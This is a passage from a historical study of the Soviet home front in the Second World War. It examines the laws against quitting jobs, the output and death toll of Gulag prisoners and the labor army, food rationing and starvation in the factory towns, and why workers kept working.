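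Papkov concludes that the tribunals had no economic benefit, and Khatanzeiskaia that punishment did not have the desired effect. Their evidence is that desertion stayed high while penalties and raids increased. This shows that the added severity achieved little, but judging the laws as a whole would require knowing how many more workers would have left if they had been free to go.

The postwar years partly test whether the June 1940 decree kept people at work, because it stayed in force after the reasons to endure had weakened. The number of quitting cases reaching the courts under the decree rose from 219,000 in 1945 to 626,000 in 1947. The law was thus less effective at keeping people at work in peacetime, which may mean that something besides the law kept them there during the war. But enforcement had also weakened. From August 1945 the people's courts could no longer try quitters in absentia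 and had to suspend each case until the police found the defendant. By January 1948 about 427,000 cases stood suspended.

Beria evidently thought that compulsion still held many workers in place. In 1946 he proposed repealing the December decree. To keep people in the Urals, Siberia and the Far East once they could leave, he wanted to raise wages there by 15 to 20 percent, sell workers houses at half price, and pay bonuses for long service. The state planning agency and the finance ministry objected to the cost of these incentives. The government did not adopt his plan and did not repeal the December decree until May 1948. According to von Geldern's *Labor Reforms*, changing jobs without permission remained a crime until 25 April 1956.

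## How much did prisoners, deported peoples and the labor army produce?

The NKVD was a large employer well before the war. Prisoners in the Gulag, its system of labor camps and colonies, dug canals, laid railways, felled timber and mined gold, mostly in remote places with harsh climates. During the war the NKVD also took charge of deported peoples, drafted Soviet Germans and captured enemy soldiers. Most figures for what these groups produced come from the NKVD's own reports, whose writers had good reason to exaggerate.

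### Who worked under the NKVD

Courts sent people with sentences of more than three years to corrective labor camps and those with one to three years to colonies, which were usually smaller, according to *All for the Front, All for Victory!*, Barnes's archival study of the wartime Gulag. The NKVD put both groups to work in its own enterprises or hired them out to other commissariats. It also held almost 490,000 people in prisons in January 1941, but they rarely worked.

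Special settlers lived with their families in places they could not leave, and had to report regularly to the local authorities. They did ordinary jobs, mostly for ordinary enterprises, and the NKVD took 5 percent of their wages to pay for supervising them. Before the war most were "kulaks." The word meant rich peasants, but officials had applied it to almost any villager who opposed the collective farms.

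The war added the labor army, whose members the state drafted because of their nationality, and a large network of prisoner-of-war camps.

| | Start of the war | 1944 |
|---|---|---|
| Camps and colonies | 2.3 million | 1.2 million (July) |
| Special settlements | 0.93 million (January 1941) | 2.14 million (January 1945) |
| Labor army | none | about 0.4 million drafted during the war |
| Prisoner-of-war camps | few | 0.64 million (October) or 1.1 million (December) |

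The settlement figures include children and old people. The rows may also overlap, because most labor army workers came from deported families, and Barnes could not tell whether the NKVD counted them among the deported.

The two figures for prisoners of war are hard to reconcile. In *L.P. Beria to I.V. Stalin on the number of prisoners of war*, a letter of 24 October 1944 republished online in 2022, the NKVD chief reported 641,358, of whom 466,431 were in camps in the rear. Barnes takes his 1.1 million from a Gulag file. To reach that number, the Red Army would have had to deliver about 460,000 more prisoners in ten weeks, so the two counts probably cover different groups. Either way, there were few prisoners of war before 1943, and their labor contributed almost nothing to the arms recovery of 1942.

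### How the camps lost half their prisoners

The number of people in camps and colonies fell by 1.1 million between the summer of 1941 and the summer of 1944, but many more than that left. Two decrees in 1941 freed 420,000 people convicted of absenteeism and other minor offenses, and the GKO freed another 157,000 in 1942 and 1943, according to Bibliotekar.ru's *Prisoners of the Main Directorate of the NKVD*, a Russian textbook account. By June 1944 the army had received 975,000 Gulag prisoners. About 400,000 of them must therefore have joined some other way, probably after finishing their sentences. The state excluded people convicted of "counterrevolutionary" and other especially dangerous crimes from the releases.

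The Gulag also released 552,000 elderly people, invalids and pregnant women early, along with 53,000 Polish and Czechoslovak citizens whose countries had become allies.

By the Gulag's own count, 822,418 prisoners died in camps and colonies between January 1941 and January 1945. One prisoner in four died in 1942, and just over one in five in 1943. In the worst months of 1942, deaths approached an annual rate of 35 percent. Food was short across the country, but the state fed prisoners last, and they had fewer ways than free civilians to find more. Their average calorie intake fell by at least 30 percent.

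Khlevnyuk (also spelled Khlevniuk) gives a higher total, 1,005,000 deaths from 1941 through 1945, in *The Economy of the OGPU, NKVD and MVD of the USSR, 1930-1953* (the initials are successive names of the ministry that ran the camps). His figure covers an extra year. But more than 180,000 of some 1.4 million prisoners can hardly have died in 1945, when the worst of the hunger was over, so the two counts must differ in other ways too. Both are probably too low, because many of the invalids whom the Gulag released were presumably close to death, and its records did not include those who died at home.

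The soldiers, invalids, foreigners and dead together numbered about 2.4 million, slightly more than the camps and colonies held at the start. The population fell by only half because the courts sent in well over a million new prisoners, including labor deserters.

The prisoners who remained were much weaker. The share fit for heavy labor fell from 35.6 to 19.2 percent, or from about 820,000 people to about 230,000. The share of women rose from 7 to 26 percent. The Gulag also lost 93,500 of its 135,000 armed guards to the front. In 1943 and 1944 the GKO tried to stop the loss of prisoners by forbidding those in defense work to leave when their sentences ended, but by then most of the strong ones had gone.

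### Deported Germans and the labor army

On 28 August 1941 the government ordered the deportation of the Volga Germans, whose ancestors had settled in Russia in the eighteenth century. The decree claimed they were hiding tens of thousands of spies and saboteurs. Twelve days later the officer in charge of the operation reported that four German agents were active in the area. Krieger (2006) reports in *Patriots or Traitors?* that by the end of the year the NKVD had moved 799,459 Soviet Germans from the European part of the country to Siberia and Kazakhstan.

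The deportation of the Germans reduced the country's food production. In eleven districts of the Volga German republic, which the German army never occupied, 908,600 hectares of farmland lay fallow. At the beginning of 1945 the former German districts had only 20 to 35 percent of their prewar population. The state also wasted the deportees' skills by barring them from large towns and sending them to collective farms. In one district of the Novosibirsk region, 574 of the 1,300 Germans fit for work were trained professionals, including 47 doctors and 22 engineers. A professor who had headed a department of microbiology worked as a farmhand.

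The labor army took many of these people away from their families. On 10 January 1942 the GKO ordered 120,000 German men aged 17 to 50 to be drafted. It assigned 45,000 of them to fell timber, 40,000 to lay railways and 35,000 to build metal plants. The men had to bring winter clothing, bedding and ten days' food, and NKVD boards could impose the death sentence on anyone who failed to report. Even so, the first call-up brought in only about 93,000 men. Ordinary labor mobilization, with much weaker threats behind it, missed its targets by a similar margin.

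Later orders widened the draft to German women and to men of other nationalities whose ancestral countries were fighting the Soviet Union, such as Finns, Romanians and Hungarians. Khlevnyuk puts the total drafted at 400,000, of whom about 220,000 went to NKVD sites and the rest to other commissariats. Krieger counts at least 350,000 Germans among the draftees, nearly a third of all Germans under Soviet control.

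Labor army conscripts were not legally prisoners, and they were entitled to wages and could belong to Communist Party branches. But they lived in guarded barracks, ate Gulag rations and did the heaviest unskilled work. At NKVD sites 12,047 of them died in 1942, or 10.3 percent of the 117,429 Germans registered there. This is well below the death rate in the camps, but many of the men had been at the sites for less than a year. The NKVD also discharged 8,073 who were completely exhausted, and most of them died soon afterwards.

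On some of the largest building sites the labor army far outnumbered the convicts. In March 1942 the camp that built the Chelyabinsk steelworks in the Urals had 2,419 prisoners and 13,234 labor army men. By January 1943 the site had 27,783 labor army workers, and another 12,683 were building the Bogoslov aluminum plant.

The deportations of 1943 and 1944 had little to do with arms production. The NKVD removed more than 600,000 people from the northern Caucasus, about 225,000 from Crimea, almost 95,000 from Georgia, and over 90,000 Kalmyks from the steppe west of the lower Volga. Most arrived in exile well after the arms recovery of 1942. The state used scarce troops and trains to move them when the Red Army was already winning.

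### What they made and built

V. G. Nasedkin, the head of the Gulag, reported on its war production in 1944. According to Barnes, who relies on this report, Gulag industries had by then made the following:

- 25.5 million mortar shells
- 35.8 million hand grenades
- 9.2 million antipersonnel mines
- 20.7 million ammunition casings
- 100,000 aerial bombs

Barnes writes "mortars" but must mean mortar shells, since the figure would otherwise mean two mortars for every Soviet soldier. The grenades came to about three for each member of the armed forces over three years. These were simple weapons that unskilled people could make in large numbers on a production line.

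Prisoners also sewed uniforms, and in western Siberia they built and worked in major defense factories, according to Bell's *Stalin's Gulag at War*. The government never gave that region's camps priority, and Bell finds that death rates in many of them were far above the official average.

Most prisoners worked in construction or logging, not in arms production. For the first three years of the war, Bibliotekar.ru lists 448,000 prisoners in railway building, 320,000 in timber camps, 310,000 in industrial construction and 268,000 in airfield and road building. These figures seem to count everyone ever sent to each kind of work during that period. About three quarters of these prisoners worked in construction. Khlevnyuk finds that the NKVD's building program shrank during the war and shifted from canals and railways toward steelworks, metal and fuel plants, and airfields.

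Nasedkin also reported that by 1944 the Gulag had hired out more than 900,000 prisoners to other commissariats. If this means 900,000 at one time, it is not believable. The camps and colonies held 1.2 million people that summer, and official data show that only 65 to 70 percent of camp inmates were working in production. That makes about 800,000 workers, many of whom worked for the Gulag itself. Nasedkin's figure probably adds up everyone hired out since the start of the war, or includes groups such as the labor army. Either way, a large share of what prisoners produced appeared in the accounts of other commissariats.

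### Barnes's calculation

Barnes estimates that Gulag industries produced 1.9 percent of Soviet gross national product (GNP), the value of everything the country produced. He takes Nasedkin's figure for their output in the first three years of the war, 10.67 billion rubles or 3.56 billion a year, and compares it with average yearly GNP for 1941 to 1943. Prisoners made up about 3 percent of the civilian workforce in those years, so on these figures the average prisoner produced less than two thirds as much as the average Soviet worker.

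The calculation has several problems, and they push the result in different directions.

Barnes includes hired-out prisoners in the workforce but apparently leaves out what they produced, since he counts only the output of Gulag industries. This makes prisoners look less productive than they were.

Barnes puts prisoners at 3.3 percent of the workforce in 1941, 3.9 percent in 1942 and 2.9 percent in 1943, an average of 3.4 percent rather than 3. Multiplying these shares by Haynes's number of home-front workers gives 2.2 million, 1.7 million and 1.3 million prisoners. Those totals are close to the whole population of the camps and colonies, so the shares seem to include prisoners too ill to work. If only about two thirds were working, the average share falls to 2.3 percent. If the Gulag also hired out just one in five of those, the remaining working prisoners made up 1.8 percent of the workforce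 and produced 1.9 percent of GNP, and the productivity gap disappears.

Nasedkin seems to have left out most construction, since he valued output at the prices for which Gulag enterprises delivered their goods. The NKVD planned 4.5 billion rubles of construction for 1940, more than Barnes's figure for a year's output. If wartime construction ran at half that level, including it would raise the Gulag's share to about 3 percent.

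GNP counts only the value that each producer adds. The price of a shell also includes steel and explosive that someone else made, and Nasedkin's total seems to count the full price. If materials made up half the value of Gulag goods, the Gulag's share of GNP would fall to about 1 percent.

**Labor army workers and special settlers.** Nasedkin's total probably includes the output of labor army workers and special settlers at Gulag enterprises, but Barnes's workforce figure leaves these workers out, as he says himself for the settlers. Counting them would lower output per worker. The settlers would have only a small effect, because in October 1941 only 4.34 percent of the exiled kulaks worked in NKVD industries. But the settlers' output elsewhere, like that of the deported Germans on collective farms, is missing from any estimate of what forced labor produced.

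In 1939 the government priced gold from Dalstroi, the NKVD's mining trust in the far northeast, at 6.9 rubles a gram, and gold from civilian mines at 15.3 to 16.7 rubles. At the civilian price, the 80 tons that Dalstroi produced in 1940 would have been worth about 0.7 billion rubles more, equal to a fifth of the yearly output that Barnes uses. Nasedkin's total may not include Dalstroi. But if the NKVD's other products were also priced low, the 1.9 percent figure is too low.

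Khlevnyuk, in *The Economy of the Gulag*, describes padded figures as one of the foundations of the camp economy. Prisoners exaggerated their work to get enough food, and their bosses passed on the inflated figures to meet their plans.

The Gulag produced between 1 and 4 percent of GNP, depending on which corrections one accepts. Barnes warns that his figures are simplified, but 1.9 percent is a reasonable guess within that range. The calculation cannot show that prisoners were unproductive, though. Better evidence that they were is a 1941 estimate by the head of the Gulag, who had no reason to understate their output. He put the output of a typical prisoner at half that of a free worker in the same job.

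A rough headcount gives an upper limit for the contribution of forced labor as a whole. At the beginning of 1942 there were about 1.7 million prisoners in the camps and colonies and about 1.7 million special settlers, including the newly deported Germans, who supplied most of the labor army's workers. If half of the settlers worked, these groups made up about 6 percent of the 43 million home-front workers. If prisoners were also half as productive as other workers, the groups contributed about 4 percent of output.

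### Where prisoners mattered more

The NKVD was much more important in a few industries than this average share would imply, according to Khlevnyuk's figures from just before the invasion.

| | NKVD share of the Soviet total |
|---|---|
| Molybdenum concentrate | 1,200 of 1,600 tons (75 percent) |
| Nickel | 9,300 of 17,200 tons (54 percent) |
| Tungsten concentrate | 1,200 of 3,220 tons (37 percent) |
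| Cobalt | 20 of 150 tons (13 percent) |
| Capital construction | 13–14 percent |
| Lumber | nearly 13 percent |

The metals went into armor steel, cutting tools and armor-piercing shells. A tank plant needed only small quantities of them but could not easily do without them. Their value in rubles was therefore very small compared with their importance for arms production.

The figures for metals are the NKVD's planned output for 1941, not its actual wartime production. One of its two big nickel plants was in Murmansk province, close to the front. The NKVD also employed free workers, so prisoners did not produce all of its share.

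Coal is harder to assess. Prisoners mined it at Vorkuta and elsewhere in the far north, and Nasedkin listed coal mines among the Gulag's defense projects. According to Khlevnyuk, the Gulag played a significant role only in the nonferrous metals and lumber industries before the war. Its coal mines must have become more important once Germany occupied the areas that had produced half of Soviet coal, but how much more is unclear.

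In construction, the NKVD's main advantage was how fast it could move people. In March 1941 the government told it to build or renovate 251 airfields within the year, and it had to find 400,000 prisoners for the job. Stalin had complained in July 1940 that convicts made up a third of the workers on projects in the far north, on the railways and in the forests. He accepted convict labor in remote areas but thought it improper to mix convicts with free workers in city engineering plants. But prisoners did work in defense factories during the war, when ordinary labor was short.

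### Did the Gulag help or hurt?

Barnes concludes that if the Soviet Union won the war through its economy, it did so despite the Gulag. Bell is more positive and sees prisoners as having played a tangible part in the victory, though with a terrible human toll. Both can be right, because prisoners made shells that the army fired but might have made more if they had been free.

Some historians argue that the Gulag was useful because prisoners did jobs that free workers would not take. Khlevnyuk summarizes their case, which covers the whole period from 1930 to 1953. The camps could supply workers to regions where attracting free labor would have been very expensive. Officials could move prisoners between projects and work them until they collapsed. The threat of the camps also disciplined everyone else, and prisoners used little of the country's scarce housing and consumer goods.

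Khlevnyuk replies that many of the projects were not worth building. In 1940 the White Sea–Baltic Canal, the Gulag's first major project, carried 44 percent of the traffic it was built for. By 1938 the government had started and then suspended work on about 5,000 kilometers of railway, much of it built by prisoners. Cheap labor made it easy to begin a project without working out whether it was needed. The prisoners' low cost was also partly an illusion. Dalstroi produced gold cheaply because it mined the richest deposits first. Between the late 1930s and 1946–47, the gold in each cubic meter of sand it washed fell from at least 19 grams to about 7.

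This reply is weaker for the war years, when the NKVD was building fewer canals and more steelworks and airfields. But the case for the camps is weaker too. In peacetime, without prisoners, the state would have had to pay free workers enough to go to the Urals or the far north. From February 1942 it could conscript them. The camps' remaining advantage was that prisoners found it much harder to leave, which mattered when hundreds of thousands of conscripts were running away.

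That control reduced the labor available to the state, which had to hold and feed prisoners who could not work and guard those who could. In January 1942, 125 prisoners at Vorkuta disarmed their guards and captured the telegraph office in a nearby town, and the NKVD needed more than a month to put down the revolt. It then greatly expanded its network of informers, from 1.7 percent of prisoners in 1941 to 8 percent by 1944. Some of these losses of labor were small, but even by the lower count, 822,418 people died in the Gulag in four years, many of whom could have worked or fought.

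The harshest part of the system wore people out fastest. In April 1943 the government introduced a punishment called *katorga*, the tsarist term for hard labor, for people who could otherwise have been sentenced to death. The NKVD gave them jobs that nobody would take, such as uranium mining, to spare the health of other prisoners. Within two years almost half of them were invalids, and a draft order of April 1945 called for at least 60,000 more *katorga* prisoners.

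Barnes's verdict therefore seems right for the Gulag as a whole, though his calculation does not prove it. The metals are the most likely exception, because the arms plants would have been in serious trouble without them and had few other sources. In most other Gulag production, the state would probably have got more work from the same people by leaving them in ordinary jobs. The state did not hold prisoners mainly for their labor. Khlevnyuk has found no document from before, during or after the mass arrests of 1937 and 1938 in which the secret police leadership proposed arresting more people to relieve a shortage of prisoners.

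## What did workers in the factory towns eat, and how many starved?

The NKVD's camps had the worst food in the unoccupied Soviet Union, but most free workers went hungry too, because the country had lost so much of its farmland and farm labor. According to Orlov's (2010) account of how wartime rationing developed, *Становление системы государственного централизованного нормированного распределения в СССР (1941-1943 гг.)*, the state had 57 percent as much flour for sale in 1942 as in 1940. The figure for butter was 55 percent, meat 50, fish 33, groats (hulled grain for porridge) 32, eggs 29 and sugar 15.

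About 60 percent of the prewar population had lived in the territory the Soviet Union still held in 1942. The supply of flour per head therefore barely changed, while sugar fell to about a quarter. Bread had to replace most other foods, although there was no more of it per head than before.

### Who had a ration card

The government introduced ration cards in Moscow, Leningrad and some nearby towns on 18 July 1941. By 10 November rationing covered almost every town in unoccupied territory. Shops sold the ration at prewar prices, so even badly paid workers could afford it when it was in stock.

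Townspeople received ration cards, as did employees of the main industries in the countryside and rural professionals such as teachers and doctors. Collective farmers received none and lived on their household plots and what the state left them of the harvest.

In about 40 large industrial and administrative centers, everyone had cards for meat, fish, fats, groats and pasta as well as bread. In other towns these foods went to canteens first, and the shops sold what was left. From December 1941 the government kept a list of important plants, mostly in the arms, fuel, chemical and metal industries, whose employees had a guaranteed ration wherever they lived.

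Ration size depended on a person's job. In January 1942 Thompson (1942), a diplomat at the American embassy, reported the Moscow rations to Washington by cable, including a new category for defense workers that would start on 1 February.

| Moscow, February 1942 | Bread per day | Other foods per month |
|---|---|---|
| Defense workers | 800 g | Same as other manual workers |
| Other manual workers | 600 g | 2.2 kg meat, 2 kg groats, 5 kg potatoes, 0.8 kg butter and oil, 0.9 kg sugar and candy |
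| Office workers | 500 g | About two thirds of a manual worker's amount |
| Adult dependents | 400 g | About a quarter |
| Children under 12 | 400 g | About a quarter |

Rations in the factory towns could be lower than in Moscow. In Magnitogorsk, the steel city in the Urals, workers outside the priority industries got 500 grams of bread, and children and dependents (people without jobs, such as housewives and the old) got 300 to 400, according to the local newspaper *Magnitogorskii metall*.

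Workers did not always get the food their ration cards promised. Thompson reported that in January 1942 Moscow shops issued only about half of the promised amounts of foods other than bread, and less to the lower ration categories. Bread sometimes ran short as well. That summer eleven districts of Tatarstan, on the Volga, owed workers bread, and bakeries elsewhere closed at times because they had no fuel. Shops often replaced meat with egg powder and butter with vegetable oil.

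In Magnitogorsk, using a ration card could also take a whole day, and people wrote their place in the queue on their palms in indelible pencil. In February 1942 the city began letting residents leave their cards with one shop or canteen, which could then plan how much bread to order.

### One day's calories

Thompson's figures allow an estimate of what three people in Moscow could eat. The estimate assumes 2 kilocalories (kcal) per gram of bread, because wartime rye bread contained a lot of water, and ordinary values for the other foods. A manual worker's monthly allowance of the other foods comes to about 800 kcal a day.

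The estimate of need assumes that a man burns about 70 kcal an hour asleep, twice that when up and about, and three to four times the sleeping rate at heavy work. On that basis, a man who slept eight hours and worked a shift of ten to twelve needed 3,500 to 4,500 kcal a day. Women and teenagers, who did much of the work, needed perhaps a fifth less.

| kcal per day | Defense worker in a heavy job | Office worker | Adult dependent |
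|---|---|---|---|
| Bread | 1,600 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Other foods, full ration | 800 | 540 | 200 |
| Full ration | 2,400 | 1,540 | 1,000 |
| With half of the other foods | 2,000 | 1,270 | 900 |
| Approximate need | 3,500–4,500 | 2,400 | 1,800 |

The food that arrived met about half of each person's needs. The figure for dependents is probably too high, since the lower ration categories received less than half of the other foods.

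The gap between the best and worst rations was wider outside Moscow. Raisa Smelaia, the teenager who worked in a munitions foundry in Kazakhstan, said in an interview quoted by Goldman and Filtzer that she received a kilogram of bread a day and her mother 300 grams. The bread was black, damp and as hard as stone.

Miners at the coal face had the highest basic ration. From June 1943, those in the Kuzbass, the coal basin of western Siberia, also got a cold breakfast and a hot dinner if they met their targets, which added roughly 700 to 1,050 kcal. With these meals, a kilogram of bread and the full Moscow allowance of other foods, a miner would have had 3,500 to 3,850 kcal on paper. A dependent with 300 grams of bread and a quarter of that allowance would have had 800 kcal, so the highest ration was four to five times the lowest.

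Historians disagree about why rations were so unequal, according to Hessler's (2016) review of *Hunger and War*, a collection edited by Goldman and Filtzer. Some commentators have argued that the system favored the people who mattered most to the state, while Goldman and Filtzer think it mainly reflected how much energy different people needed.

The Moscow figures partly support Goldman and Filtzer, since the three rations covered similar shares of need. So does a November 1942 decision to give pregnant and nursing mothers extra butter, sugar, cereals and milk, reported in *Food Rations* (1942) in New Zealand's Wairarapa Times-Age. The extra food came to about 330 kcal a day, close to the additional energy a pregnancy requires.

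The government seems to have set the basic ration categories partly by energy needs, and then added food for priority industries, high output and rank. A lathe operator in a shell factory got 200 grams more bread than one in a civilian plant, a difference that energy needs cannot explain. Managers and officials got extra meals even though they did not do heavy work.

### Where the rest came from

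A heavy worker who ate only the 2,000 kcal in the table would have been at least 1,500 kcal short a day. Body fat supplies about 7,700 kcal per kilogram, so he would have lost almost six kilograms a month and would probably have died within the year. Most workers survived four years of war, so they must have found a good deal of food beyond the ration, worked less hard than the calculation assumes, or both.

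Much of the extra food came through the plants. In February 1942 the government had factories and transport enterprises set up supply departments, and about 2,000 existed that year. The departments took over shops, canteens and more than 550 farms, and other people could not get the food they received. In the Sverdlovsk region of the Urals, trade officials gave these departments four fifths of the food supply before supplying children's homes. The daily bread ration in the homes fell from 700 grams in November 1941 to 300 in April 1942.

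Canteens served some 16 billion meals in 1943, according to Haynes. That is more than two a day for each of the 19.4 million wage and salary earners, though other people ate there too and the figure may count dishes rather than meals. Not all of these meals were additional to the ration. In towns where canteens were supplied first, many workers got groats and meat only in canteen dinners. Smelaia's mother fetched soup from the plant canteen and added water so that it would feed them both.

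Sharing of this kind weakened the system of ration categories. Smelaia received more than three times as much bread as her mother because she worked, but they shared their combined 1.3 kilograms a day. That came to about 2,600 kcal, perhaps half of what the two of them needed. A worker with a family to feed could be much hungrier than one would expect from her own ration.

Families also grew food on allotments. At a yield of one kilogram per square meter, a plot of 200 square meters produced enough potatoes for about 400 kcal a day over the year. Workers had to dig the plot after an eleven-hour shift, which was easier to manage for a family with a grandmother at home than for a conscript living in a barracks without relatives.

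Peasants legally sold food at collective farm markets, where they set their own prices. Those prices rose about sevenfold between 1940 and 1942, while ration prices stayed the same. People with savings or clothes to barter did best. Haynes points out that the poorest and least powerful gained least from trade outside the ration system.

The difference between the two prices also made theft very profitable, because a kilogram of butter taken from a ration shop was worth several times as much at the market. Shop staff gave short weight. Official recipes kept their prewar quantities until November 1943, so canteen cooks could record those amounts of meat and fat, serve less and steal the difference. Clerks issued some people two or more ration cards. By 1943 there were 112 types of card, many of them on ordinary writing paper or newsprint, which made fraud easier.

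Some workers stole to feed their families. One young woman at a cotton factory soaked her clothes in cottonseed oil, as her workmates did, so that her little brother and the rest of her family could suck it out of the cloth at home.

Officials had better access to food. They were legally entitled to extra dinners, in three grades, and to packages of food to take home. They also registered at several canteens at once, including ones meant for other people, and got goods from shops with a handwritten note instead of a ration card. Orlov concludes from the archives that this hidden redistribution mattered more than the legal privileges. The main beneficiaries were people who ran shops, canteens and plants with their own farms.

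Goldman and Filtzer use the term "self-provisioning" for cases where managers and officials diverted food. They also describe "levelling", in which managers gave food meant for others to starving workers or other vulnerable people. Both practices broke the ration rules, but levelling probably saved lives. Goldman and Filtzer find that ordinary people protested against officials' privileges, not rationing itself.

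In her chapter of *Hunger and War*, Goldman gives the state much of the credit for feeding the towns. She argues that it never left workers dependent on a free market, and that it organized even the allotments and peasant markets. Hessler considers this an outright endorsement of Soviet food policy. The bread ration did keep millions of people alive, and no private trader would have sold them bread at prewar prices. But the ration covered only about half of what they needed, and their chances of finding the rest depended heavily on family, savings and position.

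### Food as discipline

Because food came through the workplace, managers could reward and punish workers with it. Workers who met or exceeded their output norm got a second hot meal. In October 1942 the government also allowed directors to give them extra vegetables, eggs and milk from the plant's farm and first choice of scarce goods.

The same autumn, managers gained the power to cut the rations of people they considered bad workers. Several plants in Omsk, in western Siberia, re-registered workers' ration cards twice a month and took 200 grams of bread a day from anyone who had broken labor discipline. Managers at 17 Omsk plants did this to 1,280 people in November and early December 1942. The lost bread supplied around 400 kcal a day, a fifth of what the defense worker in the table above actually received.

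Cutting a worker's bread ration was much easier than enforcing the labor laws. A director could do it without a judge or the police, and the worker felt it immediately. That helps to explain why the chief prosecutor, Bochkov, thought it worked better than taking absentees to court.

Ration cards also gave workers a reason to stay in their jobs. A worker in Moscow who quit and stayed at home could at best expect a dependent's 400 grams of bread, and a fugitive from a war plant could not safely claim even that. Losing the card mattered less to people with relatives in a village, who might eat better there than in a factory barracks, and to skilled workers, because a manager who hired them illegally could get them a new one.

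Rewarding output with food worked badly for people who were already weak. On the assumptions used above, a man on 2,000 kcal used all of it to sleep, get through his hours off and stay alive during an eleven-hour shift. The energy for the work itself had to come from extra meals or from his own body. As he lost weight he worked more slowly, and eventually he missed the norm and lost the second hot meal, which left him with less energy for the next shift. A Kuzbass miner who missed the norm lost between a fifth and a quarter of his intake.

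Goldman and Filtzer describe this vicious circle, but it is not known how many workers were caught in it. The number of bread cuts in Omsk suggests that formal punishment affected a small minority. Losing the extra meal was probably more common, since it happened to anyone who fell behind.

If food was too scarce to keep everyone strong, giving more of it to the best workers may have produced more shells in the short run than sharing it equally, as long as the plant could replace those who collapsed. By 1943, most replacements were untrained villagers, so letting an experienced worker starve hurt production much more than before.

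### Who starved

Soviet doctors diagnosed starving patients with "nutritional dystrophy". The term spread from Leningrad, where the German siege cut off most of the food and between 700,000 and a million people died. But factory towns a thousand kilometers or more from the front also had cases of dystrophy, and Smelaia was one of them.

Most of what historians know about these deaths comes from Filtzer's chapter in *Hunger and War*. He compiled figures from regional registers that recorded causes of death from 1940 to 1944 and compared each war year with 1940. Hessler summarizes his results.

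From late 1941 through 1942, deaths rose steeply among infants and also increased among the old and the sick. Evacuation, hunger and epidemics of measles and typhus contributed. In 1943 and 1944 the extra deaths were mostly among men aged 30 to 59, and the main cause was starvation, often combined with tuberculosis. Starvation makes it harder for the body to contain tuberculosis, and tuberculosis causes further weight loss, so Filtzer treats the two as a single "starvation-tuberculosis complex". It was the leading cause of extra deaths in those two years in every home-front region except Moscow.

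The Urals, where many of the arms plants were, suffered badly. An anonymous contributor to a military history forum, TheMarcksPlan (2020), posted nine tables from Filtzer's chapter with a summary. According to the post, the adult death rate in Chelyabinsk, one of the main centers of tank production, was more than four times as high in 1944 as in 1940. This figure is second-hand, and the poster singled out Chelyabinsk as the most shocking case, so it can't be taken as typical of the Urals.

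According to the post, starvation caused up to 40 percent of the working days lost to illness at the tank factory in Nizhnii Tagil. That share does not measure how much output the plant lost.

In a passage that TheMarcksPlan quotes, Filtzer writes that until at least 1943 plant doctors tended to mistake the signs of advanced starvation for its early stages. These signs included a slow heartbeat, low body temperature, loss of vision and inability to stand. The doctors were under pressure to keep people at work, so they often moved such patients to lighter jobs or sent them home to rest. At that stage patients needed careful feeding, and rest alone could not save them.

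### Why the deaths were easy to miss

Total deaths in the towns did not rise nearly as much as adult deaths, because by 1943 there were far fewer young children. Before the war, children under five made up a large share of deaths, but births then fell sharply and many small children died in the first phase of the war.

Suppose, for example, that 1,000 people died in a town in 1940, half of them under five. In 1944 only 200 children under five died, because the town had far fewer of them, while deaths among everyone else doubled to 1,000. Total deaths rose by only 20 percent, so a historian who looked only at the total would underestimate how badly the town had suffered during the war.

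Food supplies collapsed in 1942, but adult deaths in the towns did not peak until 1943 and 1944. Several things probably explain the delay.

Free workers starved slowly because they began the war with some body fat, savings and possessions to sell, which they used up over a year or two. Tuberculosis also takes time to kill. In the camps, where people had less food and nothing in reserve, deaths peaked in 1942.

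Village recruits also made up more of the workforce, and many of them lived in barracks without a family or an allotment. Recorded starvation deaths may have risen partly because doctors learned to recognize dystrophy, but that cannot explain a rise in adult deaths from all causes.

### How reliable are the figures?

A reply to TheMarcksPlan's post objects that the army had taken the healthy men. Those left in the towns were more likely to be ill, so their death rate would have risen even with enough food. This is a serious problem for Filtzer's comparison with 1940, particularly for tuberculosis, because the army rejected men who had it.

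But it is unlikely to explain most of the rise. In besieged Leningrad, men also died sooner and in much greater numbers than women, and doctors there thought they were seeing the effects of starvation almost on its own, without the epidemics of earlier famines. If food was the problem, one would therefore expect middle-aged men to die first.

According to the same reply, starving evacuees from Leningrad reached the Urals in 1942 and 1943 and may have died there. This could explain more of the deaths in those years than in 1944, by which time most of the evacuees would have recovered or died.

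Calculating a town's death rate also requires knowing how many people lived there. This was hard to estimate because evacuees, recruits and fugitives came and went constantly, and the last census was from 1939. If officials underestimated the population of a town like Chelyabinsk, its death rate would look too high. But the registers also missed people who left for their villages when they became too weak to work and died there, which would make the rate look too low.

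There is no firm total for starvation deaths in the unoccupied towns. Goldman and Filtzer give 8.5 million civilian deaths from hunger and infection during the war, but that figure includes Leningrad, and most of those who died must have been under German occupation.

About 110 million people had lived in the territory that Germany had not occupied by November 1942, and a third of the Soviet population was urban. That suggests roughly 37 million townspeople, if the evacuees who arrived about balanced the men who left for the army. Perhaps 25 million were adults, and about 1 percent of them would die in a normal year.

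If adult death rates doubled in 1943 and 1944, there were about 500,000 extra deaths over the two years. If they quadrupled everywhere, as they reportedly did in Chelyabinsk, there were 1.5 million. The higher figure is very unlikely, because few towns can have been as badly off as the worst one. Some of the extra deaths also had other causes, such as industrial accidents and poisoning. But both figures leave out adults who died in 1942 and all children, so a total of several hundred thousand starvation deaths in these towns over the whole war seems plausible.

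## Why did people keep working instead of giving up in 1942?

By 1942 most Soviet workers were hungry, many lived in barracks, and the German army seemed likely to win. Governments in that position have often lost control of their economies. Harrison (2005), in *The USSR and Total War*, points out that Italy and Japan collapsed once stronger powers attacked them seriously. Among the poorer countries that were invaded, only the Soviet Union avoided complete economic disintegration.

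Russia had collapsed a generation earlier, in the First World War. It faced only a small part of Germany's army but struggled to mobilize, and by 1917 its economy, army and government had all broken down. Harrison thinks one could argue that the economic breakdown was the main cause of both the military defeat and the revolution.

The Soviet economy was slightly larger than Germany's in 1940 but only about two thirds as large in 1942. Harrison suspects that it could no longer produce enough to replace the army's losses while also keeping the population alive and its machines in repair. The government enlarged the army anyway, while the population and the stock of equipment shrank.

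Stalin's government had tried to prevent a repeat of 1917. The historian Nikolai Simonov, whom Harrison cites, argues that Soviet leaders collectivized the farms and built up heavy industry partly because they feared that another war would set the peasants against the state. Collective farming did help the state get grain in 1942, but it does not explain why most townspeople kept working when there was not enough grain to feed them.

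### Mice and rats

Harrison answers with a simple model of the choice each citizen faced. A "mouse" goes where the state sends him, accepts his ration and leaves state property alone. A "rat" dodges orders, leaves his job without permission, jumps queues and steals. Everyone in the model picks whichever behavior offers more, so the labels don't mean that mice are better people.

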